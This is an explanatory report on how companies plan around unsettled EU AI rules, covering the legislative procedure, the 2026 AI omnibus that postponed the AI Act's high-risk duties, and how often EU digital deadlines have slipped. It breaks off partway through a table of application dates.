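# How companies decide when AI rules are still being negotiated

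## How an AI rule becomes binding, and where it can still change

Companies that build or sell artificial intelligence often have to plan for laws that do not yet have a final text. A draft law may require a firm that sells software for sorting job applications to have technical documentation, human oversight and a formal assessment of the product. Legislators may still be arguing about the wording, the starting date, or whether to have the rule at all, but the firm has to set budgets, hire engineers and schedule launches anyway. Its managers therefore have to estimate how likely the rule is to change, and by when, and then decide what to do now based on that estimate.

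Much of the recent experience comes from the European Union, whose AI Act became law in 2024 with duties that were to start in stages. An amending law, the AI omnibus, postponed the strictest of those duties and took effect in July 2026, six days before they would have begun. A companion proposal on data protection, privacy and incident reporting, the data omnibus, is still under negotiation. Both omnibuses follow the same legislative procedure, and who can change what depends on the stage.

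### From proposal to publication

Three institutions make most EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes a proposal. The European Parliament, which represents citizens, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, must then agree on the same text. The AI Act is a regulation, and under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* a regulation applies directly in every member state. (A directive binds states to a result and leaves them to write the national law.) So a company does not have to wait for national versions of the AI Act, and it cannot expect a milder text in some member states.

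Almost everything can still change at the proposal stage. For the data omnibus, the Commission collected views for four weeks in the autumn of 2025 and presented its text on 19 November, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Two changes matter a good deal to AI developers. Pseudonymised data, meaning records in which codes replace names, would no longer count as personal data for a company that has no means of re-identifying the people. Under some conditions, companies could also train AI systems on personal data without consent by relying on their "legitimate interest" as the legal ground. None of this binds anyone yet, and the Commission may alter its proposal until the Council has acted.

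The Parliament and the Council then each adopt a negotiating mandate, the position they will take into talks. In the Parliament, a committee can decide to negotiate on the basis of its own report. Political groups or members who together make up a tenth of the Parliament have until the end of the following day to demand a vote of the full Parliament. *Understanding trilogue* (Del Monte, 2025), a briefing from the Parliament's research service, reports that members challenged 20 of 187 committee mandates in the 2019–2024 term and overturned none. The full Parliament adopted another 93 mandates by vote. The committee vote therefore in effect fixed the Parliament's opening position for about two mandates in three, while the wording of the rest stayed open until the full Parliament had voted.

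EU governments do not need to be unanimous to agree on a mandate. The Council of the EU announced its data omnibus mandate on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026), though Germany, Austria and Estonia had voted against it. Rudl (2026) reported their votes in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, an article for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org.

A mandate can undo much of a proposal. White (2026) reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments kept the existing definition of personal data and preferred national portals for incident reports to the single EU portal the Commission wanted. Rudl reported that they also rejected a browser setting that would have let users refuse tracking on all sites at once, though they kept legitimate interest as a ground for AI training. A developer that began rebuilding its data pipeline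 around the Commission's proposed definition in November 2025 would have seen member states oppose that definition by February and one of the two legislators formally reject it by October.

The three institutions negotiate the common text in trilogues, closed meetings that the EU treaties do not mention. The rapporteur, the member in charge of the file, leads the Parliament's team, which includes "shadow" rapporteurs from the other political groups. According to Del Monte, negotiators work from a document with four columns, one for each institution's position and one for the emerging compromise. Staff usually deal with the more technical points in separate meetings, and politicians negotiate the contested ones. Anything on which the two mandates differ can still change at this stage, and outsiders see little of the process. Wording on which the mandates already agree is about as settled as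 it can be before a deal.

No rule fixes the number of trilogue meetings. In the 2019–2024 term there were 973 for 415 legislative files, and 118 of those files needed none. A trilogue can also end without agreement, as a round on the AI omnibus did in spring 2026, according to IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*.

When negotiators settle, they have a provisional agreement, which is not yet law. The responsible committee approves it in a single vote, the full Parliament votes on it, and the Council adopts the same text. Members of Parliament can in principle still propose amendments, but any that passed would force a renegotiation with the Council, so they are under strong pressure not to change the content. The timing is less certain, and the old law applies as written until both institutions have adopted the new one and it has entered into force. A company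 counting on an agreed postponement is therefore still bound by the original deadline if the final votes come after it.

For practical purposes, the treaty does not set a timetable. It allows up to three readings, in which the text passes between the Parliament and the Council, but the first reading has no time limit. Time limits start to run only after the Council has adopted a formal first-reading position (for instance, three months for the Parliament at second reading and six weeks for a conciliation committee). By Del Monte's figures, 86% of proposals in the 2019–2024 term ended at first reading, and the remaining 14% closed at an early second reading, on a text negotiated before the Council had taken its formal position. A forecaster therefore cannot derive an adoption date from the procedure, because the date depends on how much the negotiators disagree and whether they face an outside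 deadline.

After adoption, the presidents of the Parliament and the Council sign the law, and the EU publishes it in its Official Journal. The law enters into force on the date it specifies or, if it gives none, on the twentieth day after publication. For the AI omnibus, the legislators chose the third day after publication because the deadline they were moving was near. The final text appears in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

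### Entry into force and application

A law becomes part of the legal order when it enters into force, but its duties bind companies only from the application date, which can be years later. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and had a general application date of 2 August 2026. Product teams care mostly about the application date, and legislators can still amend the law at any time between the two dates.

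The application date also determines which products are exempt. If a company lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk AI system on the EU market before that date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Lawyers call this exemption grandfathering. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. Postponing the application date gives companies more time both to prepare and to launch products under the old rules.

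The AI Act has several application dates, roughly one for each kind of duty. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. Eight prohibitions at the unacceptable level, covering practices such as social scoring and emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025. A ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, followed on 2 December 2026. Developers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build applications, have had duties since August 2025, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the AI omnibus left these unchanged. Transparency duties began on 2 August 2026, but generators already on the market got four extra months to comply with the duty to mark synthetic text, images and sound. Legislators moved the dates for high-risk systems,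 which carry the heaviest requirements. Stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as sorting CVs or scoring credit, now have until 2 December 2027. AI built into products covered by their own safety laws, under Annex I, has until 2 August 2028.

### What adoption leaves open

A published regulation still lacks much of the detail engineers need. The AI Act states its high-risk requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail largely to harmonised standards. Once the EU has officially referenced such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. A company that builds before the standard exists has to interpret the general terms and may have to redo the work.

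The Commission fills in other parts of the rules. It has published guidelines on transparency, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content, the law firm Cobalt reports. Unlike following a harmonised standard, following a code does not create a presumption of compliance. By 1 August 2027, the Commission must explain how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of their own sector's law. By 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, it must publish guidance, with a voluntary template, on how to monitor high-risk systems after sale.

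Some of the details still to be decided will become binding law through delegated acts, which the Commission uses to supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law under a power the legislators have given it. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union requires the Commission to use such acts by 2 August 2027 to specify where sector laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements can be dropped. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend the period by three more. This would affect makers of medical devices, whose high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028. If the Commission acted at its deadline and the objection period was extended, a manufacturer would learn which requirements it could drop about six months before they applied.

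Although the regulation applies directly, each member state sets its own penalties, which may include warnings and non-monetary measures as well as fines. Each must also set up authorities to supervise companies. With some exceptions, however, the Commission's AI Office has sole charge of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system. Two companies with similar products can therefore have different supervisors.

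The legislators can always pass another amending law, which goes through the same procedure from the start and can change at the same stages.

### Four uncertainties

A company may not know whether a rule will come, when it will come, what it will require, or how authorities will enforce it. It helps to separate these four questions because the company would respond to each differently.

The changes proposed in the data omnibus may never be adopted. Work done solely to take advantage of them is wasted if the proposal fails. It is safer to spend on things that are useful either way, such as a record of which personal data went into which model.

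Doubt about the AI Act's high-risk rules has mostly been about when they will apply, which is closer to a scheduling problem. A company that expects to need the work eventually has to decide how late it can start without rushing, and how much it would save by starting later.

When it is unclear what a rule will say, it makes sense for firms to favour work they can easily change. For example, a firm can collect test results and logs in a general form now, then fit them to a template once the Commission publishes one.

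A company may know a rule's exact text and the date it applies but not how strictly it will be enforced. It can talk to the likely supervisor, record the reasons for its interpretation and decide how much legal risk to accept. It can also do nothing, betting that nobody will check. Managers who call this "waiting for clarity" are confusing it with a decision to wait until the rule is clearer.

Uncertainty about a rule's details or enforcement can make its deadline uncertain too. Legislators said they moved the dates for the high-risk rules because standards, guidance and national authorities were all late. Forecasting a deadline therefore means following the standards bodies as well as the Parliament.

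### The choices open to a company

Faced with an unsettled rule, a company has five basic options, and it can combine them:

- comply now with the text as it stands;
- wait until the text or the date is firmer;
- do part of the work, usually the part that will be needed under any likely version or that takes longest;
- change the product so that the rule no longer covers it, or withhold it from that market;
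- try to influence the text, directly or through a trade association.

A sunk cost is money or effort that a company has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose a firm has spent €400,000 of a planned €1 million on an assessment when legislators propose a postponement. The firm should ignore the €400,000 and decide whether the remaining €600,000 is better spent now or later. Before it had spent anything, though, the prospect of not getting the money back was a good reason to hesitate.

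A probability forecast attaches a number to an event that people can later check, for example "a 60% chance that the Parliament adopts its data omnibus mandate by 31 March 2027" (an illustrative figure). "Delay looks likely" is too vague, because two managers may both agree with it while one has 55% in mind and the other 95%. A company with a costly product to redesign could make opposite decisions at those two probabilities.

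As of December 2026, the AI Act's new high-risk dates are law, but guidance and delegated acts are still due in 2027. Trilogues on the data omnibus cannot begin because the Parliament, unlike the Council, does not yet have a negotiating mandate. Rudl reported in October that the Parliament's position was due in February. The Parliament's talks have since paused because of divisions within its largest group, the European People's Party, according to *Digital Omnibus*, a 7 December news item from the Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv.

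## The 2026 postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules

In July 2025 the European Commission ruled out any pause in the AI Act. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the AI omnibus postponed them. For a company selling software that sorts job applications, 2 August remained the legally binding date until 27 July 2026, while the date it could reasonably expect changed several times.

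### July to November 2025: a denial, then a proposal

By mid-2025, businesses and some governments were calling for a stop-the-clock law, a short amending law that mainly postpones application dates. When a journalist asked about this on 4 July, the spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stop the clock," and ruled out a grace period too. In the transcript of the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), he explains that the Parliament and the Council had put the deadlines into law and that the Commission's job was to enforce them.

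That was accurate, but it covered only what the Commission could do under the existing law. Regnier did not rule out proposing a new law, and in the same answer he mentioned a "simplification omnibus" due later that year. Another journalist then cited an interview in which Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had reportedly said that a decision on stopping the clock would come the following month. Regnier did not contradict her. A careful listener could have concluded that the deadline was binding and that senior officials were considering moving it.

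The proposal followed on 19 November. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the high-risk duties would start only after the Commission had confirmed that standards and other support were available, and after a further transition period. But duties for stand-alone systems would start no later than 2 December 2027, a delay of at most 16 months, and those for AI built into regulated products no later than 2 August 2028, a delay of at most 12 months.

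This left planners with a range of possible dates. The rules would bind the seller of CV-sorting software from 2 August 2026 if the proposal failed or was adopted too late, from 2 December 2027 if the standards were still not ready, or from sometime in between if the Commission declared them ready sooner. A columnist in IAPP's *A view from Brussels* told readers they would not know which scenario applied until late spring. The law had not changed, so a company that wanted to comply under every scenario still had to prepare for August 2026.

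### March and April 2026: agreement on dates, but no deal

The negotiating mandates of March 2026 removed much of this uncertainty. The Parliament and the Council both dropped the link to standards and set the start at the latest dates allowed by the Commission's proposal, so companies no longer had to guess when the Commission would consider the standards ready. They still did not know whether the two institutions could finish the whole law before August.

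Lawmakers had made it harder to adopt the omnibus in time by adding to it. The Commission had not proposed a ban on certain deepfakes, but the Council's mandate included one, heise online's *Omnibus AI Act* reported. In comments published by the Council of the EU, Ireland supported using the omnibus to add what became the Act's ninth prohibition, on child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Finland warned that new prohibitions would push adoption closer to August, and that companies needed to know the rules well in advance.

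Negotiators met on 28 April and talked for 12 hours. The talks collapsed at around two in the morning, IAPP reported, over which law should govern AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery, medical devices and toys, rather than over the ban.

Annex I of the AI Act lists those product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly, alongside the product law. A manufacturer of a medical device with a high-risk AI component has to meet both sets of requirements, though it can do so in a single assessment. For products in Section B, most of the AI Act does not apply directly, and the EU instead writes matching AI requirements into the product law. The Parliament wanted to move product laws from Section A to Section B, but the Council refused.

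Those who wanted the change, including the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that existing laws already covered many of these products. The manufacturer Siemens called for an end to "double regulation". Brando Benifei, who was negotiating for the Parliament, was wary of a complete move, which he said would break up a common framework into "twelve separate compliance logics". The complaint about duplication was only partly right, because the AI Act already lets manufacturers build AI checks into their existing risk and quality management. But the Commission's guidance on how to do this is not due until August 2027, so manufacturers have had to work it out alone.

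After the talks failed, both legislators still supported the new dates, but those dates had no legal force and the old deadline was 95 days away. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the Parliament, said that European companies that had prepared now faced "regulatory chaos". Laura Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act as a parliamentary adviser, thought the dispute could stop the omnibus from passing at all. A company that had stopped preparing in March because everyone agreed on December 2027 had taken a bigger risk than it probably realised. It had correctly predicted what the legislators wanted, but it also needed them to settle a separate argument about product safety before the old deadline.

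### The May compromise

People close to the talks had expected them to resume after two weeks, but negotiators reached a deal sooner, on 7 May. The Brussels Times reported it under the headline *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

Negotiators gave the Parliament what it wanted for one product law, the Machinery Regulation. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moves that law to Section B. The Commission must add AI requirements to it through delegated acts that apply by 2 August 2028 and provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those written for the AI Act.

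Medical devices, toys and the other products stayed in Section A. Negotiators let the Commission use delegated acts to drop overlapping AI Act requirements for these products. They also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or similar purposes is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

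The deal also changed other parts of the Commission's proposal. The Commission had proposed giving generators already on the market until 2 February 2027 to meet the duty to mark synthetic content with a machine-readable sign such as a watermark, according to *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. Negotiators cut the extra time from six months to four, according to another law firm, Pinsent Masons, so a provider that had planned its engineering work around February lost two months.

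### June to August: passing the law in time

The deal of 7 May was provisional, and the binding deadline remained 2 August 2026 for another 81 days. The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council made its own decision on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). By then the text was very unlikely to change in substance, and the main risk was administrative delay.

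The EU published the regulation on Friday 24 July, and it entered into force on Monday 27 July, six days before the old deadline of 2 August. If it had been published a week later, it would have entered into force on 3 August, a day after the deadline. Managers who relied on the deal in May were assuming that legal review, translation and publication in the Official Journal would all happen on schedule. That was a reasonable assumption, but anyone who wanted to avoid a brief period of illegality still needed a plan for August.

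On 2 August the rest of the AI Act became generally applicable, and the high-risk requirements did not. The table sets out the changes.

| Duty | Original date | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | When support is ready, plus a transition period; 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | When support is ready, plus a transition period; 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |
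| Marking AI-generated content: systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 February 2027 | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content: newer systems | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on "nudifier" apps and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Other transparency duties, such as telling users they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | No change | 2 August 2026 |

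### Why "the Act will be delayed" was a poor forecast

The EU postponed only part of the AI Act, so a prediction in late 2025 that the Act would be delayed was of little use to many companies. The delay applied to the seller of CV-sorting software, but a company running a customer-service chatbot still had to tell users that they were dealing with AI from 2 August 2026, as planned. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists the labelling of deepfakes among the duties that also kept their date, and warns companies not to be misled by headlines about a delay.

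An image generator launched in July 2026 had until December to add machine-readable marks, while one launched in mid-August needed them from the first day. Both had to comply with the new ban from 2 December. The ban is broader than the phrase "nudifier app" suggests. It covers systems built to make the prohibited images, and also a general-purpose image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make the prohibited images.

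A developer following only the Commission's proposal would have missed the ban, which was not in it. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the ban came from the Parliament during the trilogues, but the Council's mandate shows that a version of the idea was already under discussion in March. Either way, developers had a few months' warning of a new legal duty in a law that most people were describing as a postponement.

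The omnibus changed several other duties without moving their dates much or at all:

- Companies no longer have to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. They must take measures to support it. The Commission had wanted to go further and hand the main responsibility to itself and the member states.
- Providers and users of any AI system may process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, to find and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary. Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission had proposed a looser test of necessity.
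- Firms just above the size limit for small businesses can use simpler technical documentation and face lower maximum fines. The Commission estimated that its proposals would extend small-business benefits to another 8,250 companies.
- The Commission's AI Office gained powers to inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on the companies it supervises.

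It therefore makes sense to forecast each duty separately. A company with several products may need one forecast for the start of the high-risk requirements, another for marking, and a third for duties that do not exist yet. These duties are related because the same negotiators settled all of them in one law, but in this case they turned out quite differently.

### Did the duty to register move?

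Even after the omnibus was published, it was unclear when providers had to start registering stand-alone high-risk systems in an EU database, which the AI Act requires before they put the systems on the market. On 28 July, Henning (2026) observed in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* that the omnibus had not postponed the separate article containing this duty. Companies might therefore still have to register from 2 August 2026, even though the Commission did not expect to have the database until the second half of 2027.

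Taken literally, the final text supports that reading. The omnibus postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. The chapter outline alongside the European Commission's *Article 71* puts registration in Section 5. The new list of dates does not move Section 5, so it falls under the general date of 2 August 2026.

There are good reasons to doubt that the legislators intended the literal reading. The Section 1 rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply to stand-alone systems until December 2027, so it is hard to see how a provider could have to register a high-risk system before then. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for its pilot database also asks providers for a declaration of conformity, in which a company states that its system meets the Act's requirements, but those requirements are postponed. Conformity assessment is also in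 Section 5, so under the literal reading companies would have to assess their systems against rules that do not yet apply.

The lack of an explicit postponement for the registration duty is most likely a drafting gap. But the Commission's answers on the pilot database give no start date for registration, and relying on a likely reading of the law protects a company less than an explicit postponement would. Companies can, with little effort, collect the registration details now, record why they think the duty has not started, and ask the supervisor. Those under the AI Office have slightly more reason to do so, because the office can fine them for breaching any provision that applies.

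An AI system used in a sensitive area can still fall outside the high-risk category, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The Commission wanted to exempt providers of such systems from registering. Legislators rejected this and kept the duty with a shorter form, according to the law firm Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* (2026).

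### The arguments over the delay

The legislators' official reason, given in the regulation, was that the late standards, guidance and national authorities threatened the proper application of the high-risk rules and could make compliance much more expensive. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to designate their authorities. The omnibus was published almost a year after that deadline. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), written after its publication by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, found that only a few countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points. In some countries, a company that complied on time might not have known whom to ask about the rules.

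More than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, but the postponement for stand-alone systems was 16 months.

Opponents pointed out that job applicants and borrowers will go without the Act's high-risk safeguards for 16 months longer than planned. Systems already on the market when the rules take effect are largely exempt, so the delay also gives companies an incentive to launch early. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, told the news site Tech Policy Press that this incentive was strongest for the riskiest systems, which face the most obligations. The site's article *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes a campaigner from Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, who raised the same concern. Neither offered data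 on how many companies would launch early, but the incentive follows directly from the rules.

The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor issued a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. Taylor Wessing reports that they advised against dropping registration for exempted systems because doing so would undermine accountability and public trust. They also opposed weakening the AI literacy duty. Civil society groups shared the concern about registration, because without it a provider that wrongly decided its system was exempt would have been much harder to find.

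These objections changed the content of the law more than its timing. The final law kept the registration requirement, restored the strict test for using sensitive data, and left companies with a weaker AI literacy duty. The final dates for the high-risk rules were the latest the Commission had proposed. From March onwards, forecasters could be much more certain of the postponement than of the relaxations that accompanied it.

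Some critics thought the omnibus did too little for companies. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and argues that Brussels mainly bought itself time. That time has not yet solved the problem of unfinished standards. The Parliament's research service, in its AI Act timeline of 21 October 2026, counted one published harmonised standard, on quality management, with the rest still in development. Because the legislators removed the link between the standards and the start of the duties, the high-risk rules for stand-alone systems will apply from 2 December 2027 even if the remaining standards are not ready, unless the EU amends the law again.

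## How often EU digital deadlines slip

Before estimating whether the AI Act's new dates will hold, or when the data omnibus will pass, a company can check how often comparable EU deadlines have slipped. That frequency is the base rate, and the past cases used to calculate it are the reference class. There seems to be no standard dataset of EU digital deadlines, so a forecaster has to build one by hand and decide what counts as a case, which considerably affects the result.

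People use "slip" for four different events:

- legislators adopt a law later than expected, or the Commission withdraws the proposal;
- the Commission or the standards bodies deliver guidance or standards late;
- member states are late in passing national laws or appointing authorities;
- legislators move the application date itself.

Only postponing a law's application date reliably gives a company more time. Late guidance leaves engineers fewer weeks to work with the finished document before an unchanged deadline. Late adoption can help or hurt, depending on whether the company feared the new law or was relying on it.

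### How long EU laws take to pass

In the 2019–2024 term, EU legislative procedures that ended at first reading took an average of 17 months, and the small minority that ended at second reading took an average of 39 months (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

Neither the 17-month average for first-reading files nor the 39-month average for second-reading files is a good guide to how long a digital law takes. According to the European Parliament's activity report for the term, the first-reading average includes files under an urgent procedure, which the Parliament used 61 times, mainly for Brexit, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. Those files took 1.7 months on average, and without them the first-reading average was 20 months. The second-reading average is too high because almost all of the 60 files were proposals linked to the EU's seven-year budget. The Commission had published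 these proposals in 2018, and they then had to wait for a new Parliament after the 2019 elections.

The EU's main digital laws have taken a little longer to pass than the typical law agreed at first reading. The median time from proposal to signature was 23 months for eight of them, from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 to the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. The quickest took 18 months, the AI Act took 38 and the GDPR took 51.

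The AI omnibus was fast by that standard but slow compared with other recent laws that postponed EU duties. The Council gave its final approval a little over seven months after the proposal, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported, and publication came after about eight months. The other postponements are a closer comparison because most of the eight digital laws created new regimes, while the omnibus amended an existing one and had a deadline to beat.

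| Postponing law | Proposed | Published | Time taken | Timing against the old date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, Regulation 2023/607 | 6 January 2023 | 20 March 2023 | 10 weeks | 14 months before |
| Deforestation, Regulation 2024/3234 | 2 October 2024 | 23 December 2024 | 12 weeks | 7 days before |
| Sustainability, Directive 2025/794 | 26 February 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 7 weeks | In the first financial year that companies were to report on |
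| Deforestation, Regulation 2025/2650 | 21 October 2025 | 23 December 2025 | 9 weeks | 7 days before |
| AI omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744 | 19 November 2025 | 24 July 2026 | 35 weeks | 9 days before |

Three of the five postponement laws reached the Official Journal less than ten days before the deadline they were moving. For those three, legislators used at least 90% of the time between proposal and deadline, whether they had ten weeks or eight months. The time available seems to predict a law's speed better than the amount of other material in it. The second deforestation law also changed who had to file which statement, and it still passed in nine weeks. A company hoping for a postponement can therefore expect the law, if it comes, to come shortly before the deadline.

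A delay can be agreed almost too late to take effect. Negotiators agreed on the second deforestation delay in December 2025, but the old deadlines would still apply unless the EU published the text before the end of the year, according to the European Parliament's *Deforestation law*.

### What speeds a law up or slows it down

Political scientists study legislative speed with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. It estimates the chance that legislators will adopt a pending proposal in a given month. It can also include proposals that are still unfinished, which an average of adopted laws leaves out.

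*In the shadow of the European Council* (Bressanelli, Koop and Reh, 2026) examines 2,139 EU files from 1999 to 2024. Adopted files took 21 months on average, and one in ten took more than three years. With other features of the files held constant, proposals that the Commission presented as a response to a crisis were about 1.8 times as likely as other proposals to be adopted at any given moment. Directives were about a fifth less likely to be adopted at any given moment than other laws, and proposals that widened the EU's powers were about 15% less likely than those that did not. Longer proposals and those with more press coverage also took longer to adopt.

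Proposals named in the conclusions of the European Council, the summit of national leaders, tended to be adopted sooner, but the effect faded after about a year and a half and was gone by 30 months. Proposals on the Commission's own priority list took longer than others. Bressanelli and colleagues suspect this is because controversial proposals are the ones that need to be on the list. The Commission's enthusiasm for simplifying digital law is therefore weak evidence that any particular simplification will pass soon.

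In *Time is of the essence*, Kirpsza (2022) examined 599 controversial acts proposed and adopted between 1999 and 2009. Urgent proposals were adopted faster, as were those negotiated ahead of a European election. Trading concessions within a single proposal also sped up adoption, while bargains that linked several proposals slowed it. The AI omnibus fits this pattern fairly well. It had a hard deadline, and the Commission had kept it legally separate from the data omnibus, so a dispute over the definition of personal data could not delay it.

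Hurka and Haag (2019), in *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU*, found that longer proposals took more time, with the largest effect about two years in. They had measured 889 Commission proposals for *Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union* (2020). References to other EU laws had a much smaller effect. Some proposals in simple, repetitive language became harder to finish after two years. The repetition came from clauses giving the Commission power to adopt delegated acts, and legislators often disagree about such clauses.

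The data omnibus has more of the features linked to slow lawmaking than the AI omnibus had. It amends rules on several subjects, has attracted a lot of attention and has no deadline of its own. But these studies cover every field of EU law, so a forecaster can use them to decide which way to adjust an estimate, but not by how many months.

### Proposals that never become law

Averages based on adopted laws leave out the proposals that failed. In the 2019–2024 term, the Commission withdrew 43 proposals and the legislators completed 415, so about 9% of concluded files were withdrawn.

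The best-known digital case is the ePrivacy Regulation, which would have covered online tracking and the confidentiality of messages. The Commission proposed it in January 2017 and wanted it to apply from May 2018, together with the GDPR. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal. In the same announcement it dropped the AI Liability Directive, a September 2022 proposal that would have made it easier to claim compensation for harm involving AI.

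Once negotiators reach a provisional agreement, a law is much less likely to fail. The European Parliament's activity report names six files from the term in which a deal ran into trouble in the Council. One was the directive on platform work, which covers the management of workers by algorithm. Negotiators reached a deal on 12 December 2023, but it did not get the necessary majority among governments, and a new deal followed on 8 February 2024. In the worst case, on social security for people who move between countries, governments rejected one deal in 2019 and another in 2021, and the file is still unfinished. About 300 laws went through trilogues in that term, so six is roughly 2%. The Parliament called the number "worrying", but a company that treats a provisional agreement as 95% likely to become law would be about right, although the date of adoption is less certain.

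### Late codes, standards and guidelines

The AI Act's supporting documents have a poor record.

| Document | Due | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | 2 May 2025 | Delivered on 10 July 2025 | 10 weeks |
| Harmonised standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, then August 2025 | First one published in October 2026, others still in development | About 14 months past the second deadline for the first one |
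| Guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft published on 19 May 2026 | 15 weeks for the draft alone |

King & Spalding's *No 'Stop the Clock' For the EU AI Act* (2025) pointed out that the code arrived about three weeks before the duties it explains took effect. The Commission still kept the start date of 2 August 2025. Developers of large models had followed drafts for months, so the final text will not have been a complete surprise, but they had very little time to adapt to last-minute changes.

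The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, according to the Parliament's research service. The standards bodies missed the first deadline and, by autumn 2025, the extended one too. The Commission has not yet requested standards for general-purpose models, and for now it points developers to the code of practice.

On 26 January 2026, a week before the high-risk guidelines were due, senior Commission official Renate Nikolay gave the first public hint of a delay, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reported that officials wanted more time to work in comments from outside the Commission. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* counted this as the second missed deadline.

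When IAPP reported on the draft in May, the high-risk rules were still legally due to apply on 2 August. Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act* gave 23 June as the end of the consultation on the draft and advised most businesses to use the draft as a guide in the meantime. Without the postponement, companies would have had 40 days between the end of the consultation and the start of their duties. The draft already included the new dates, as Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* noted, about ten weeks before they became law.

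Some of this lateness was predictable well in advance. In October 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users to see guidelines on EU AI Act interplay* that the Commission planned guidelines on how the AI Act fits with data protection, product safety and copyright law. They were due in the third quarter of 2026 at the earliest, just before or just after the high-risk duties were then due to start.

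The new schedule leaves little room for another delay. Guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale is due on 2 September 2027. If it is ten weeks late, as the code was, companies will get it in mid-November. If it is 15 weeks late, it will arrive two weeks after the duties for stand-alone systems start. It would be sensible to plan as if the guidance will not be ready in time.

### Late member states

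The EU did not move the deadline for NIS2, a 2022 directive on cybersecurity in essential services, even though most member states missed it. They had to write the directive into national law by 17 October 2024. In November the Commission opened infringement cases against 23 of the 27, using its formal procedure for governments that break EU law. Companies in countries without a national law often had no authority to register with and no national rules to follow.

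Such lateness is also common outside the digital field. In *Monitoring the application of European Union law in 2023, 2024 and 2025* (2026), the European Parliament counted 1,461 open infringement cases in 2023, 1,493 in 2024 and, on preliminary figures, 1,559 in the first seven months of 2025. These totals include cases where a law was applied wrongly as well as cases where it was passed late, so they do not show how often deadlines are missed. The Parliament also complained that the Commission had published no monitoring report for 2024, ending a practice that went back to 1983.

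Under the AI Act, too, a company's duties start on schedule even if its government has not yet named a supervisor. The omnibus also gave governments an extension. Each now has until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can test AI systems.

### Application dates that moved

The table lists the main EU digital laws since 2016, with the dates each law contained when legislators adopted it, to help estimate how often the EU moves the application date itself. It lists the parts of the AI Act separately.

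| Law | Main subject | Application date at adoption | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Personal data | 25 May 2018 | Yes |
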